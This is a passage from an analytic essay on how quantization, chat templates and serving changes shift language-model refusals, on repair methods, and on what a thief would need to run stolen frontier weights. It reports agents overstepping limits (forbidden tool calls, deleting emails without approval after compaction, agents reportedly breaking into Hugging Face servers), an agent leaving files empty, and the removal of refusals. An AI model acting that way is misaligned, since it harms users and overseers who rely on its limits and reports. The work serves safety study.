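| Model | Safety score, original | Safety score, best ordinary method | Safety score, alignment term | Ability, original | Ability, best ordinary method | Ability, alignment term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
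| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

Safety here means accuracy on SafetyBench, and ability means average accuracy on 11 standard tasks. The alignment term added about four minutes to a 22-minute conversion of Llama-2-7B on one GPU.

The gains are small, and only the one for Llama-3.1-8B is more than a point. That model's score varied between 58.1 and 60.1 as the researchers tried different values of α, and they kept the value that scored best on this same test. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and Kharinaev and colleagues found that such a test can miss a complete loss of refusal. Wee and colleagues report that their Qwen2-7B build also resisted harmful requests better than ordinary builds, but they compared it only with quantizers that have no safety aim, not with *Q-resafe*.

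**Safety training that resists noise.** A developer can also prepare the model before anyone rounds it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, start with 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then add a short stage that never computes a gradient in the usual way. It nudges the weights in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures how well the model handles safety examples each time. The update is

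g = v·[f(w + βv) - f(w - βv)]/(2β)

where w is the weights, v the random direction, β the size of the nudge and f the loss, which is lower when the model behaves more safely. The software then moves the weights against g, towards the side with the lower loss. Because it judges the model only by its disturbed versions, it favours weights whose near neighbours are also safe, and a rounded copy is one such neighbour.

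These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on HarmBench:

| Version | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| After the noise stage as well | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary safety training. With 4-bit weights, the noise stage made no difference on this measure, although two other ways of scoring the replies showed further drops of 1.0 and 3.7 points. It adds only 152 seconds to the 19 minutes of training. Together, the two stages lowered the average ability score by 1.2 points at 16 bits and 3.1 points with 4-bit weights.

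Liu and colleagues concentrate the noise stage on the layers where disturbance harms safety most, but their results leave the value of this targeting unclear. Compared with the targeted version, a version that updated all layers had a lower attack success rate (6.7%) with 4-bit weights but a higher one (14.0%) when the activations were also 4-bit.

Kaya's results suggest a further limit of training a model to resist random noise. The training should make the model respond less to any small error, but it doesn't include the specific error pattern that a given quantizer will produce, and that pattern determines which way refusals shift.

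### Repairing a finished copy

A wrong template, a high temperature or a faulty cache does not change the weights, so correcting it restores the original behaviour. A badly rounded copy has permanently lost information, but anyone with the original weights can quantize them again by another method and repeat the paired test. In Kaya's study, Q4_K_M did not shift either of the two models that the default 4-bit method had shifted.

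*Q-resafe* repairs the rounded copy itself. The original and the copy both answer the same prompts. The software marks the original's answer as the better of each pair and trains the copy to prefer it, a technique called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It changes only the weights that matter most for safety, which it ranks by the score

|W·∂L/∂W|

where W is a weight and L is the model's loss on the prompts. A weight scores high if it is large and the loss responds strongly to it. By default the software updates the top 60%, then rounds the changes to the copy's low-precision format.

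Llama-2-7B-Chat originally fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests. The 4-bit copies made by four ordinary quantization methods fulfilled between 16.9% and 42.3%, while the repaired 4-bit copy fulfilled 1.8%. The repair was weaker at 2 bits, where the repaired copy fulfilled 12.4% and the ordinary copies fulfilled between 36.9% and 82.0%.

Choosing which weights to update mainly saves time. Ordinary DPO reached the same 2.4% as *Q-resafe* on one 4-bit build but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2. Updating only the top 20% of weights was faster still but left the rate at 13.9%. The repair didn't appear to reduce the model's ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the repaired copy scored 7.1 and the original 6.65. Rounding and repairing a model shouldn't make it better at conversation, so the extra training or noise in the test probably explains the difference.

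A version without training keeps the most safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. At a temperature of 0.95, the attack success rate was 29.8% for the original Llama, 37.1% with AWQ and 30.6% with this method. But if this version also protects 60% of the weights, it averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so the file is larger than a plain 8-bit copy.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, address a different kind of damage. They take a model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning and try to restore them while converting it to 8 bits. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original chat model to separate the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. Then, as they round the fine-tuned model, they adjust only the quantizer's scaling and clipping settings, aiming to keep the activations for harmless requests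 close to what they were and to move those for harmful requests to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

In the main test, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful:

| Model | Harmful replies, fine-tuned | Harmful replies, after *Q-realign* | Ability, fine-tuned | Ability, after *Q-realign* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |
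| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |

The repair took about 40 minutes for a 7B model on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Lyu and colleagues' remedy, adding the safety prompt only after fine-tuning, brought Llama's rate to 15.0% with no extra computing time.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned and tested their models with the Alpaca prompt template, which Lyu and colleagues found weakened the original Llama-2's refusals. Some of the harm that *Q-realign* removes may therefore come from the template, and restoring the proper one might remove part of it without further repair.

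The method worked less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama's harmful rate was 13.6% and its ability score fell to 45.4%. With both at 4 bits, the harmful rate dropped to 2.9%, but ability fell to 28.4% and the text became incoherent. Tan and colleagues call that low rate meaningless, because a model that can't write sensible answers can't write harmful ones either. Reporting only a safety score for any repair could hide the same failure.

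### What each method needs

| Method | Full-precision weights | Safety data | Reference outputs | Correct chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Of the original | Harmful and harmless prompts | Replies from the original | Needed to run the original |
| Token check | Of the specified model, at its specified precision | None | Recomputed for every reply | Needed to catch template errors |
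| 8-bit weights | For the conversion | None | None | Needed only to serve the model |
| Quantization-aware training | Yes, with the training software | Needed to protect refusals | None | Needed for the training examples |
| Alignment term | Of the chat model and its base model | None | Token probabilities from both | Not needed for the conversion, which uses Wikipedia text |
| Noise-resistant training | Yes | Safety training examples | None | Needed for the training examples |
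| *Q-resafe* | Of the original | Prompts, which can be harmless | Replies from the original | Needed to run the original |
| *Q-realign* | Of the fine-tuned model and the original | Harmful requests, without replies | Activations from the original | Needed to run the original |

If the original model is unavailable, *Q-resafe* allows another well-behaved model, such as GPT or Claude, to supply the preferred answers. The copy would then learn to refuse what the substitute refuses, which may differ from what the original refused.

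The chat template matters most when a method learns from the original model's behaviour. If someone runs the original with the wrong template, it may comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Q-resafe* would then label those compliant replies as the better answers and train the copy to give them. A paired comparison with the same misconfigured original would wrongly suggest that the copy had kept its safety behaviour.

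## What would a thief have to rebuild to run a stolen frontier model?

Someone who copied only the weights of a frontier model would still need the software to run it. They would have to work out the architecture, find or reconstruct the tokenizer and chat template, choose sampling settings and spread the model over many chips. If they had also taken the developer's code and configuration, they could skip much of this work, as long as they used the same kind of chip. Either way, the cost of memory would give them a reason to quantize the model.

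### Few known thefts

There is little public evidence about stolen models. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their models' weights. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on the letters, notes that only a few cases of stolen weights are known. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained far more often about distillation, in which Chinese companies allegedly train their own models on the outputs of American ones. A distilled model has its own weights, and its developer already knows how to run it.

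The research organisation RAND (2024) counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither case is much evidence of how hard it would be to run a stolen model whose design is secret, because Meta had published a paper and code for LLaMA, and hobbyists soon had both models running in ordinary open-source software. A thief might also end up with a quantized copy, which is what Mistral's chief executive said had leaked.

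RAND sorts possible thieves into five classes by their resources. They range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. For each class, RAND describes a security level that should keep those thieves out. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of these five levels. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

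In a risk report from August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). If these assessments are right, the most likely successful thief is a state, which could also afford a large team of engineers to get the model running.

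### Weights alone, or weights and code

A thief who gets the weights will probably get other things too. In the short post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee assumes that such an attacker has probably also taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is much less information, many more employees need to know it, and an engineer can leave with it in their head. In a letter to AI companies, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asks how many people have access to weights or "weight-adjacent assets", which presumably include code and configuration.

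Some of the knowledge isn't in any file. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the knowledge is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people, and a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, allegedly to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights or source code, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

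The two kinds of thief would face quite different jobs:

| Part | With the weights only | With the code and configuration too |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Infer it from the tensors and guess the rest | Read it in the model code |
| Tokenizer | Find a published one or reconstruct it | Copy it |
| Chat template | Guess it from how the model behaves | Copy it |
| Sampling defaults | Try likely values | Copy them |
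| Splitting across chips | Write it, or adapt open software | Reuse it on the same chips, rewrite it for others |
| Number formats | Choose and test them | Reuse them where the chips support them |

### Working out the architecture

RAND lists only enough computing power and the architecture as requirements for running stolen weights. The architecture is the fixed design that sets what the model calculates and in what order, and RAND thinks a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, was a little more cautious. He said that you can't always fully infer the exact architecture, but that this and the other missing pieces are "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights yourself.

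The names and shapes of the tensors show much of the model's architecture. The layer numbers in the names give the number of layers. If a table with one row per token has 200,000 rows and 8,192 columns, the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and 8,192 activations pass from each layer to the next.

Other design choices can't be read from the shapes of the weight matrices. Models run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns could serve 32 heads of width 128 or 64 heads of width 64, and it would look the same in the file. In a mixture-of-experts model, the file shows how many experts exist but not how many the model should use for each token. It also doesn't show the constants the model uses to calculate how far apart two words are, or every detail of how a layer rescales its numbers.

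The thief can test a guess about the architecture by running ordinary text through the model and checking how well it predicts the next token. If ten design choices are unknown and each has three conventional options, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, and testing them all at ten seconds each would take about a week. This search fails if the developer invented a new operation that isn't among the options. The thief would then have to rediscover it, which is a research project of unknown length. Frontier developers mostly keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't say how many such inventions a current model contains.

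Testing on ordinary text also finds large mistakes more easily than small ones. The wrong number of heads would probably produce nonsense. A slightly wrong position constant might cause no visible errors until a conversation becomes very long. The wrong number of active experts might also go unnoticed, since the model in *SafeStart* was about as resistant to attack with six experts as with its usual eight.

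How much a thief has to rebuild also depends on the file format. A commenter on Banerjee's post pointed out that a bare list of numbers would be harder to interpret than a saved program object, which may describe the model's structure. A bare list wouldn't mark where one tensor ends and the next begins. But developers need to load their own files, so the files probably include the tensors' names and shapes.

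### Tokenizer, template and settings

The weights identify tokens only by number, so even with a perfectly reconstructed architecture, the thief needs the tokenizer to know which number stands for which fragment of text. The developer may have published the tokenizer or reused one from an earlier model. If not, the thief has to solve something like a substitution cipher with perhaps 200,000 symbols. Common words would be the easiest to identify because they appear often, while the special markers of the chat template would be among the hardest because they don't stand for ordinary text.

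A thief who knew the markers but not the template would still have to guess how to arrange them. If the template was as intricate as Gemma 4's or OpenAI's harmony, that would include the order of the markers, where the system message goes, how tool calls look and how the model separates its reasoning from its answer. The thief would probably start with a plain exchange between a user and an assistant, and might stop there if the answers looked good, as answers reportedly can with Ollama's shortened Gemma 4 template.

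Sampling settings are the easiest part to replace, because there are only a few numbers and the thief can change them in seconds. Developers mostly recommend temperatures not far from 1 for their open models. The system prompt is harder to recover. The developer's software adds it to each conversation as ordinary text, so the thief can't read it out of the weights, though they can write a new one.

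A thief who also took the code and configuration would have most of these parts, but they might be scattered, because large companies often split a service across many interdependent programs. The template could be in one, the sampling defaults in another and the system prompt in a third, so a thief could take much of the code and still miss a piece.

### Fitting the model into memory

Developers of frontier models don't usually publish parameter counts, so this example assumes a trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model takes up 2 TB. In NVFP4, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight, it takes up about 0.56 TB. On chips with 128 GB of memory each, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, the weights alone need 16 chips at 16 bits and five in NVFP4.

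The chips also have to hold the KV cache, which grows with every token. Suppose the model has 60 layers, and in each layer it stores two lists of 128 numbers for each of eight heads. Every token then adds

60 × 2 × 8 × 128 = 122,880 numbers

to the cache, or about 0.25 MB at 16 bits. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, which is normal for a coding agent, needs about 25 GB. With 16 chips, or 2,048 GB in all, the thief has this much room:

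| Weights stored at | Size of weights | Chips for the weights alone | Left for the cache on 16 chips | Long conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 16 | 48 GB | 1 |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 8 | 1,048 GB | 42 |
| 4.5 bits | 563 GB | 5 | 1,485 GB | 60 |

All of these figures are a little too high because real systems need some memory for other things, but they still show why a thief would want to quantize. Two servers with eight chips each can barely handle one long conversation at 16 bits, but can handle dozens at once at 4.5 bits.

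Quantizing also speeds up generation, because the chips read the weights from memory for every new token. If a mixture-of-experts model uses 50 billion of its parameters per token, the chips read 100 GB for each token at 16 bits and about 28 GB at 4.5 bits.

The strength of this pressure depends on what the thief wants. Banerjee argues that thieves are unlikely to make money by selling access to a stolen model, since a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. A thief with a handful of users could afford full precision. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost about $420,000 a year, or roughly 0.5% of the $78 million that RAND quotes as the reported cost of training GPT-4. Doubling the number of chips to make room for more conversations would still cost less than $1 million a year.

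RAND's figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model assumes a busy service. A single user who gets 20 tokens a second receives 72,000 tokens an hour, which would cost about 67 cents per thousand on the 16 chips above. With few users, each token is expensive but the total bill is low, so a state could easily do without the saving from quantization, though a criminal group probably couldn't.

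Saving memory matters more if the thief wants to run many copies at once. Banerjee thinks stealing an unreleased model could be worthwhile if the model speeds up AI research, because a country that is behind could use it to catch up. A laboratory that runs thousands of research agents day and night would need thousands of chips. At that scale, even a rich state would benefit from cutting the memory for the weights by nearly three-quarters.

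A thief might not have to quantize at all. Some developers already train their models to run at 4 bits, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2 Thinking. If the stolen model's developer served it that way, the thief could run the same build the developer had tested, as long as their chips supported the format. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever takes the weights may compress the copy before transferring it. That could leave the thief with no full-precision original.

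### Splitting the model and changing chips

Even at 4.5 bits, the hypothetical model is too large for one chip. There are two basic ways to split it. The simpler one gives each chip a few layers, so a model with 64 layers on 16 chips has four on each, and the activations pass from one chip to the next. With only one request in the system, 15 of the 16 chips are idle at any moment. The alternative is to cut every layer's matrix into 16 strips. Each chip multiplies its own strip by its own part of the input, and the chips add up their partial results:

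W·x = W(1)·x(1) + W(2)·x(2) + … + W(16)·x(16)

All the chips now work on every token, but they must exchange results in every layer, so the links between them must be very fast. Large services often combine the two methods. Open programs such as vLLM can already split well-known architectures, and a thief could adapt that code if the stolen model resembled one of them. An unusual architecture would need new code, and mistakes in how the chips combine their results can be hard to find.

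Stolen serving code helps much less on a different kind of chip. The fastest parts of a serving stack are usually written for particular hardware, and the compiler, number formats and links between chips also change with the hardware. For example, two of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 arose only on its TPUs.

Companies have moved very large open models to Chinese chips quickly. In early February 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese hosting company, began offering R1 and V3 on Huawei's Ascend chips. V3, which has the same architecture as R1, had been public for about five weeks. DeepSeek had released V3's weights in an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend chips of the time couldn't calculate with, so engineers had to convert the weights to another format. Changing chips can therefore force engineers to change a model's precision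 even when memory is plentiful.

The Ascend case shows that unfamiliar chips needn't stop a well-resourced organisation. It is weaker evidence of how long a thief would take, because the engineers had the published weights, the model code and a detailed technical report, and Huawei knows its own chips well. Even with such help, a first attempt can go badly, as when vLLM lost most of Kimi K2's tool calls.

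A thief with the developer's code would also find unexplained lines in it. Anthropic's own engineers misjudged code like this when they removed the workaround that had been hiding the top-k fault. Someone porting stolen code to new hardware would often have to decide which lines still matter, without being able to ask the people who wrote them.

### Something to compare with

Once the model runs, the thief has to work out whether it runs correctly. If the developer already sells the model, the thief could send the same questions to the official service and to the stolen copy, then compare the answers. The developer's filters and random sampling would make the comparison rough, but it would still reveal large errors, as similar tests of hosting companies have.

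The thief has no such check for a model that the developer has not released. They could run standard benchmarks, but might not know what score to expect. If the model solved 70% of a set of hard problems, they couldn't easily tell whether the original solved 70% or 80%. The developer's test reports would help, if the thief had stolen those too. Otherwise, the thief would probably stop looking for errors once the model was useful enough for their purpose.

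## How much less safe would the thief's copy be?

Nobody has published a test of a stolen frontier model, so we have to rely on experiments on other models. Judging from these, the copy would probably behave differently from the original and could well refuse less, but we can't estimate by how much.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for a less safe copy has four steps:

1. A thief has to change the number format, the chat template, the settings or the hardware, and often several of them.
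2. Each of these changes can alter what a model refuses.
3. The checks that people normally run on a copy can miss the change.
4. The copy may therefore be less safe than its new owner believes.

Because a stolen copy lacks parts of the developer's setup, we can safely infer that most thieves would have to change something. A thief who also took the code and configuration, owns the same chips as the developer and serves only a few users could come close to the original setup.

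Researchers have directly measured how these changes affect refusal, though mostly in small open models, and the results range from no change to a near-total collapse. As a made-up example, suppose a thief makes four changes, each with an independent 30% chance of noticeably shifting refusals, and half of all shifts are towards compliance. The chance of at least one shift is 1 - 0.7^4, or 76%, and the chance of at least one towards compliance is 1 - 0.85^4, or 48%. This illustrates why "different" is a safer prediction than "less safe". Template mistakes would raise the 48% figure, because in most tests they made models comply more.

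The best-supported step in this argument is that ordinary checks can miss a change in safety behaviour. Several of Kadadekar's builds refused less often while their quality scores held steady, and Kaya shifted a model's refusals with an error too small for a likelihood check to detect. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of builds from 8 bits down to 2, reports that models with similar accuracy may give quite different answers to individual questions.

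Even an owner who tests refusals can easily test too little. A copy whose refusal rate has fallen to 90% still has a 35% chance of refusing ten harmful requests in a row. Testing one topic may also reveal little about another. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, sent requests from seven ethical domains to five open models of 12 to 70 billion parameters. Mistral Nemo 12B complied with every request to design surveillance systems, but it helped with human trafficking in only 26.7% of cases.

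The conclusion that the copy is less safe than its owner believes is an inference, and it applies to owners who assume that the developer's published safety results also describe their copy. It doesn't apply to an owner who expects nothing from the model's safety training.

### Owners who want no refusals

Many thieves would remove the refusals on purpose, making any accidental loss of them irrelevant. Banerjee expects attackers to train away a stolen model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. People already do this routinely with open models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, one altered to stop refusing. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for that word on Hugging Face finds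 more than 8,000 models.

Owners with lawful purposes may also want fewer refusals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the safeguards on advanced closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack, so it used open-weight models to help investigate.

I think this objection is largely right about refusals. An accidental weakening adds little for someone who wants harmful answers, because they could have weakened the refusals themselves in an afternoon.

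A thief who removes a model's refusals so that it will write malware still wants other behaviour that safety training covers, such as following instructions, reporting results truthfully and leaving the thief's own files alone. Removing refusals may also unintentionally weaken other abilities. The altered Qwen3-4B in *Silent Alarm*, for example, had lost most of its ability to recognise danger. A thief who has deliberately altered a model therefore has even less reason to expect the developer's results to hold.

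### Could a skilled team find the errors?

A state could assign good engineers to look for serving errors, and engineers do find them. But the people who fixed open models usually had a reference to compare against. For example, the vLLM engineer who fixed Kimi K2's tool calls compared them with those from Moonshot's own service.

The work can be slow even with help. A commenter in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* recalls that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a decently sized effort, although the engineers had a paper describing the model and a faulty implementation to start from. A strong team would probably still get a stolen model working, but it would look hardest for errors that make the model less useful.

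A team that decided to test the copy's behaviour would also need to design the test well, because a single test could lead it to a confident but wrong conclusion. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compares how well 8-bit and 4-bit builds of two small models recover when a tool temporarily fails. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 8-bit build scored from 50 points worse to 35 points better than the 4-bit build, depending on which of five prompts Hu used. For Llama-3.1-8B under one prompt, the 8-bit build's 28.3-point lead became a 15-point deficit when Hu scored the same logs with a stricter rule about output format.

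### Larger models and shifts towards refusal

Frontier models may cope with rounding better than the small models in most studies, as Reflection AI's Beam did. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from a different task, judging whether statements are true. On statements containing "not", the accuracy of one 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 93.2% to 49.4%, no better than guessing, but another 2-bit build scored 92.0%. A 2-bit build of the 70-billion-parameter version fell only from 97.2% to 94.8%.

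Other results don't fit a simple rule about size. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, rounding to 4 bits doubled one kind of error in Gemma-4-31B but had no such effect on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B. A model's error rate before rounding predicted damage better than its size did, though even a high rate didn't always lead to damage. Size also gives no obvious protection against a wrong template or a badly chosen temperature.

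Rounding can also make a model refuse more, as it did with Llama-3.2-3B in Kaya's jailbreak test. That doesn't make the copy less safe in the usual sense, though the model also refused harmless requests more often. An owner annoyed by needless refusals might remove the model's refusals altogether, leaving the copy less cautious than if rounding had never changed it. This is a guess about how people would behave, and no experiment has tested it.

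### The missing reference

A thief who has the full-precision weights can compare a quantized build with them, but only inside the thief's own setup. The full gap between the developer's model and the thief's copy has two parts:

R(dev) - R(copy) = [R(dev) - R(own)] + [R(own) - R(copy)]

R(dev) is the refusal rate of the model as the developer runs it, R(own) is the rate of the full-precision weights in the thief's software, and R(copy) is the rate of the quantized copy in that same software. The thief can measure only the difference between R(own) and R(copy). Suppose R(dev) is 95%, R(own) is 80% because the thief's chat template is slightly wrong, and R(copy) is 79%. A paired test of the thief's two versions would find a loss of one percentage point, but the real loss is 16 points.

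The developer's public service, if there is one, is a poor benchmark for the copy's refusals because it may include filters. If the model alone refuses 80% of harmful requests and a filter blocks half of the rest, the service refuses 90%. A perfect copy would then refuse ten percentage points less often than the service, and the thief might look for a fault that doesn't exist. Sending hundreds of harmful requests to the service also attracts attention. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A thief could send harmless questions more safely, but those would mostly test the copy's ability rather than its refusals.

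A thief who steals an unreleased model has no public service to compare it with. The person who started the forum thread wondered whether thieves would end up with an "inferior bizarro model". One reply suggested that a wrong activation function (a small formula that each layer applies to its intermediate results) might not be obvious, because language models are "weirdly resilient". If so, the copy would still work, but the thief would have no reason to look for the error.

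As partial substitutes, the thief could choose the template under which the model most reliably ends its turns and keeps to a consistent format, or compare the copy with an earlier model from the same developer, if one is on sale. Neither would confirm that the copy refuses the same requests as the original. A single stray space in the template can change refusals without spoiling the format, and developers change what their models refuse from one version to the next.

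The original model isn't a perfect standard for safety either. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI was running the models itself. If a stolen copy's agents did something similar, the thief couldn't easily tell whether the copy had inherited the behaviour or a porting mistake had caused it.

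### Honesty

The limited evidence on honesty is reassuring. When Fu and colleagues asked quantized models to label statements true or false, most 4-bit builds did nearly as well as the originals. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97.2% of simple statements correctly at 16 bits, 95.1% with AWQ and 96.8% with GPTQ. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-14B with AWQ, which fell from 91.8% to 73.7% on pairs of statements joined by "and", though the model's GPTQ build did slightly better than the original. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Llama-2-13B's share of truthful answers fell by about three points at 4 bits.

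Quantized models gave false answers when the prompt told them they were dishonest assistants who always lie. Their activations still separated true statements from false ones, so they seem to have kept the knowledge and followed the instruction. This is a weakness if someone else can write the prompt, but it is poor evidence that quantization by itself makes a model dishonest.

These tests measure whether a model recognises a falsehood. An owner who gives an agent a week's work needs to know whether it reports that work truthfully, and no published study appears to compare original and quantized models on this. *SteerDistill* (2026), a paper on a method for training quantized agents, describes an agent that created the files it had been asked for but left some of them empty. If such an agent then reports the job as finished, it misleads its owner, whatever the cause.

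### Tool calls outside the agent's role

More measurements exist for agents that use tools. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* had models act as customer-service agents with simulated customers. In the telecom test, the agent could use one set of tools, and the customer could operate their own phone. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B over 456 conversations at each precision:

| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
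|---|---|---|
| Tool calls outside the agent's list | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed tool calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations that used up the limit of ten errors | 5 | 46 |
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |

In nearly all the forbidden calls, the agent tried to use real tools that only the customer could use, such as the switch for airplane mode. It made far more of these calls after rounding. The final score barely reflected the increase because the test allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation. With a limit of two, the gap between the builds would have been 16.7 points instead of 1.3.

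The test software rejected every forbidden call, so no harm followed. A thief's system might have looser permissions and allow some of those calls. Some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone, so an agent's ability to recover from errors wouldn't help.

Errors of this kind rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task, and 8-bit builds were close to the originals. Simply prompting the agent to diagnose each failed call and try again cut Gemma's forbidden calls at 4 bits to 2.9%. But someone has to look at the individual tool calls to know that this repair is needed.

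Quantized agents can also reach a similar score in a different way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 by testing and revising its programs. The AWQ-quantized version solved none without running code and 25 by testing and revising. This change is harmless in a programming contest, but it matters more when each extra action affects a real system.

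The software around a model can matter more than the model's precision. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool use in Polish at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. One 7-billion-parameter model performed about equally well at every precision down to 3 bits, but giving it one chance to correct a malformed step raised its success rate at 8 bits from 44.8% to 56.7%. The same chance made no difference for an 11-billion-parameter model at 8 bits.

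### Rules that vanish in long runs

An agent that works for hours produces more text than its context window can hold. Its software then replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, that rule is no longer in the agent's context. A thief without the developer's agent software would have to write or borrow code for this step too.

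*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It obeyed at first. After compaction, the user asked it to continue, and it deleted ten emails without approval.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often this happens in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent received a rule, worked for a while and then got a request that broke the rule. No agent broke the rule while it was still in view, but after one compaction they broke it 30% of the time. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for rules that safety training also supports, such as not revealing private data. Chen used very short summaries, which probably exaggerates the effect. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates the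 cause better. Its agents never overstepped their limits when the summary kept those limits, but did so in 87% of cases when it left them out.

The model that writes an agent's summaries has a large influence on how the agent behaves. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from summaries by DeepSeek's model. A thief who saved money by having a cheaper model write the summaries could change the agent's behaviour without changing its weights.

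Commercial models also lose rules on long tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. The first compaction summary left out about one of the three on average, and about two were missing by the tenth. After the first, each compaction removed roughly 7% of the remaining rules. This loss was hard to detect from task scores, which barely changed for the two models with million-token context windows when compaction happened earlier and more often.

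This is a practical problem because a thief who is short of chips has a reason to set a lower context limit, which saves memory by keeping the KV cache small. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run with a limit of 160,000 tokens, while models with a limit of 380,000 averaged two or fewer. Developers' own agents also compact their context, so a stolen copy is worse off only if its software summarises more often or less carefully. Chen found that rules in the system message survived intact, because agent software typically keeps that message whole. A thief who knew this could avoid much of the problem at no extra cost by putting rules there.

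We don't know whether quantization itself makes an agent drift from its assigned goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most leading models keep to a goal under ordinary pressure, though many can drift if their context already favours departing from it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents increasingly broke rules in their system prompts when pressure from their environment appealed to a value such as security or privacy. No published study appears to have repeated either test on a quantized copy, or checked whether a quantized model's summaries leave out more rules than the original's.

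### A criminal group, a company and a state agency

The same loss would matter differently to different owners. Nobody has studied real ones, so these entries are guesses from their likely motives:

| Owner | Likely use | What it would probably test | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Fraud and break-ins | Whether the model does the job | Agents that go beyond the intended target |
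| Company | Internal coding, research and office work | Standard benchmarks and its own tasks | Weaker refusals, and agents that ignore company rules |
| State agency | Surveillance, weapons work and AI research | Its own tasks, perhaps with paired tests of each build | Agents that leave their task during long runs |

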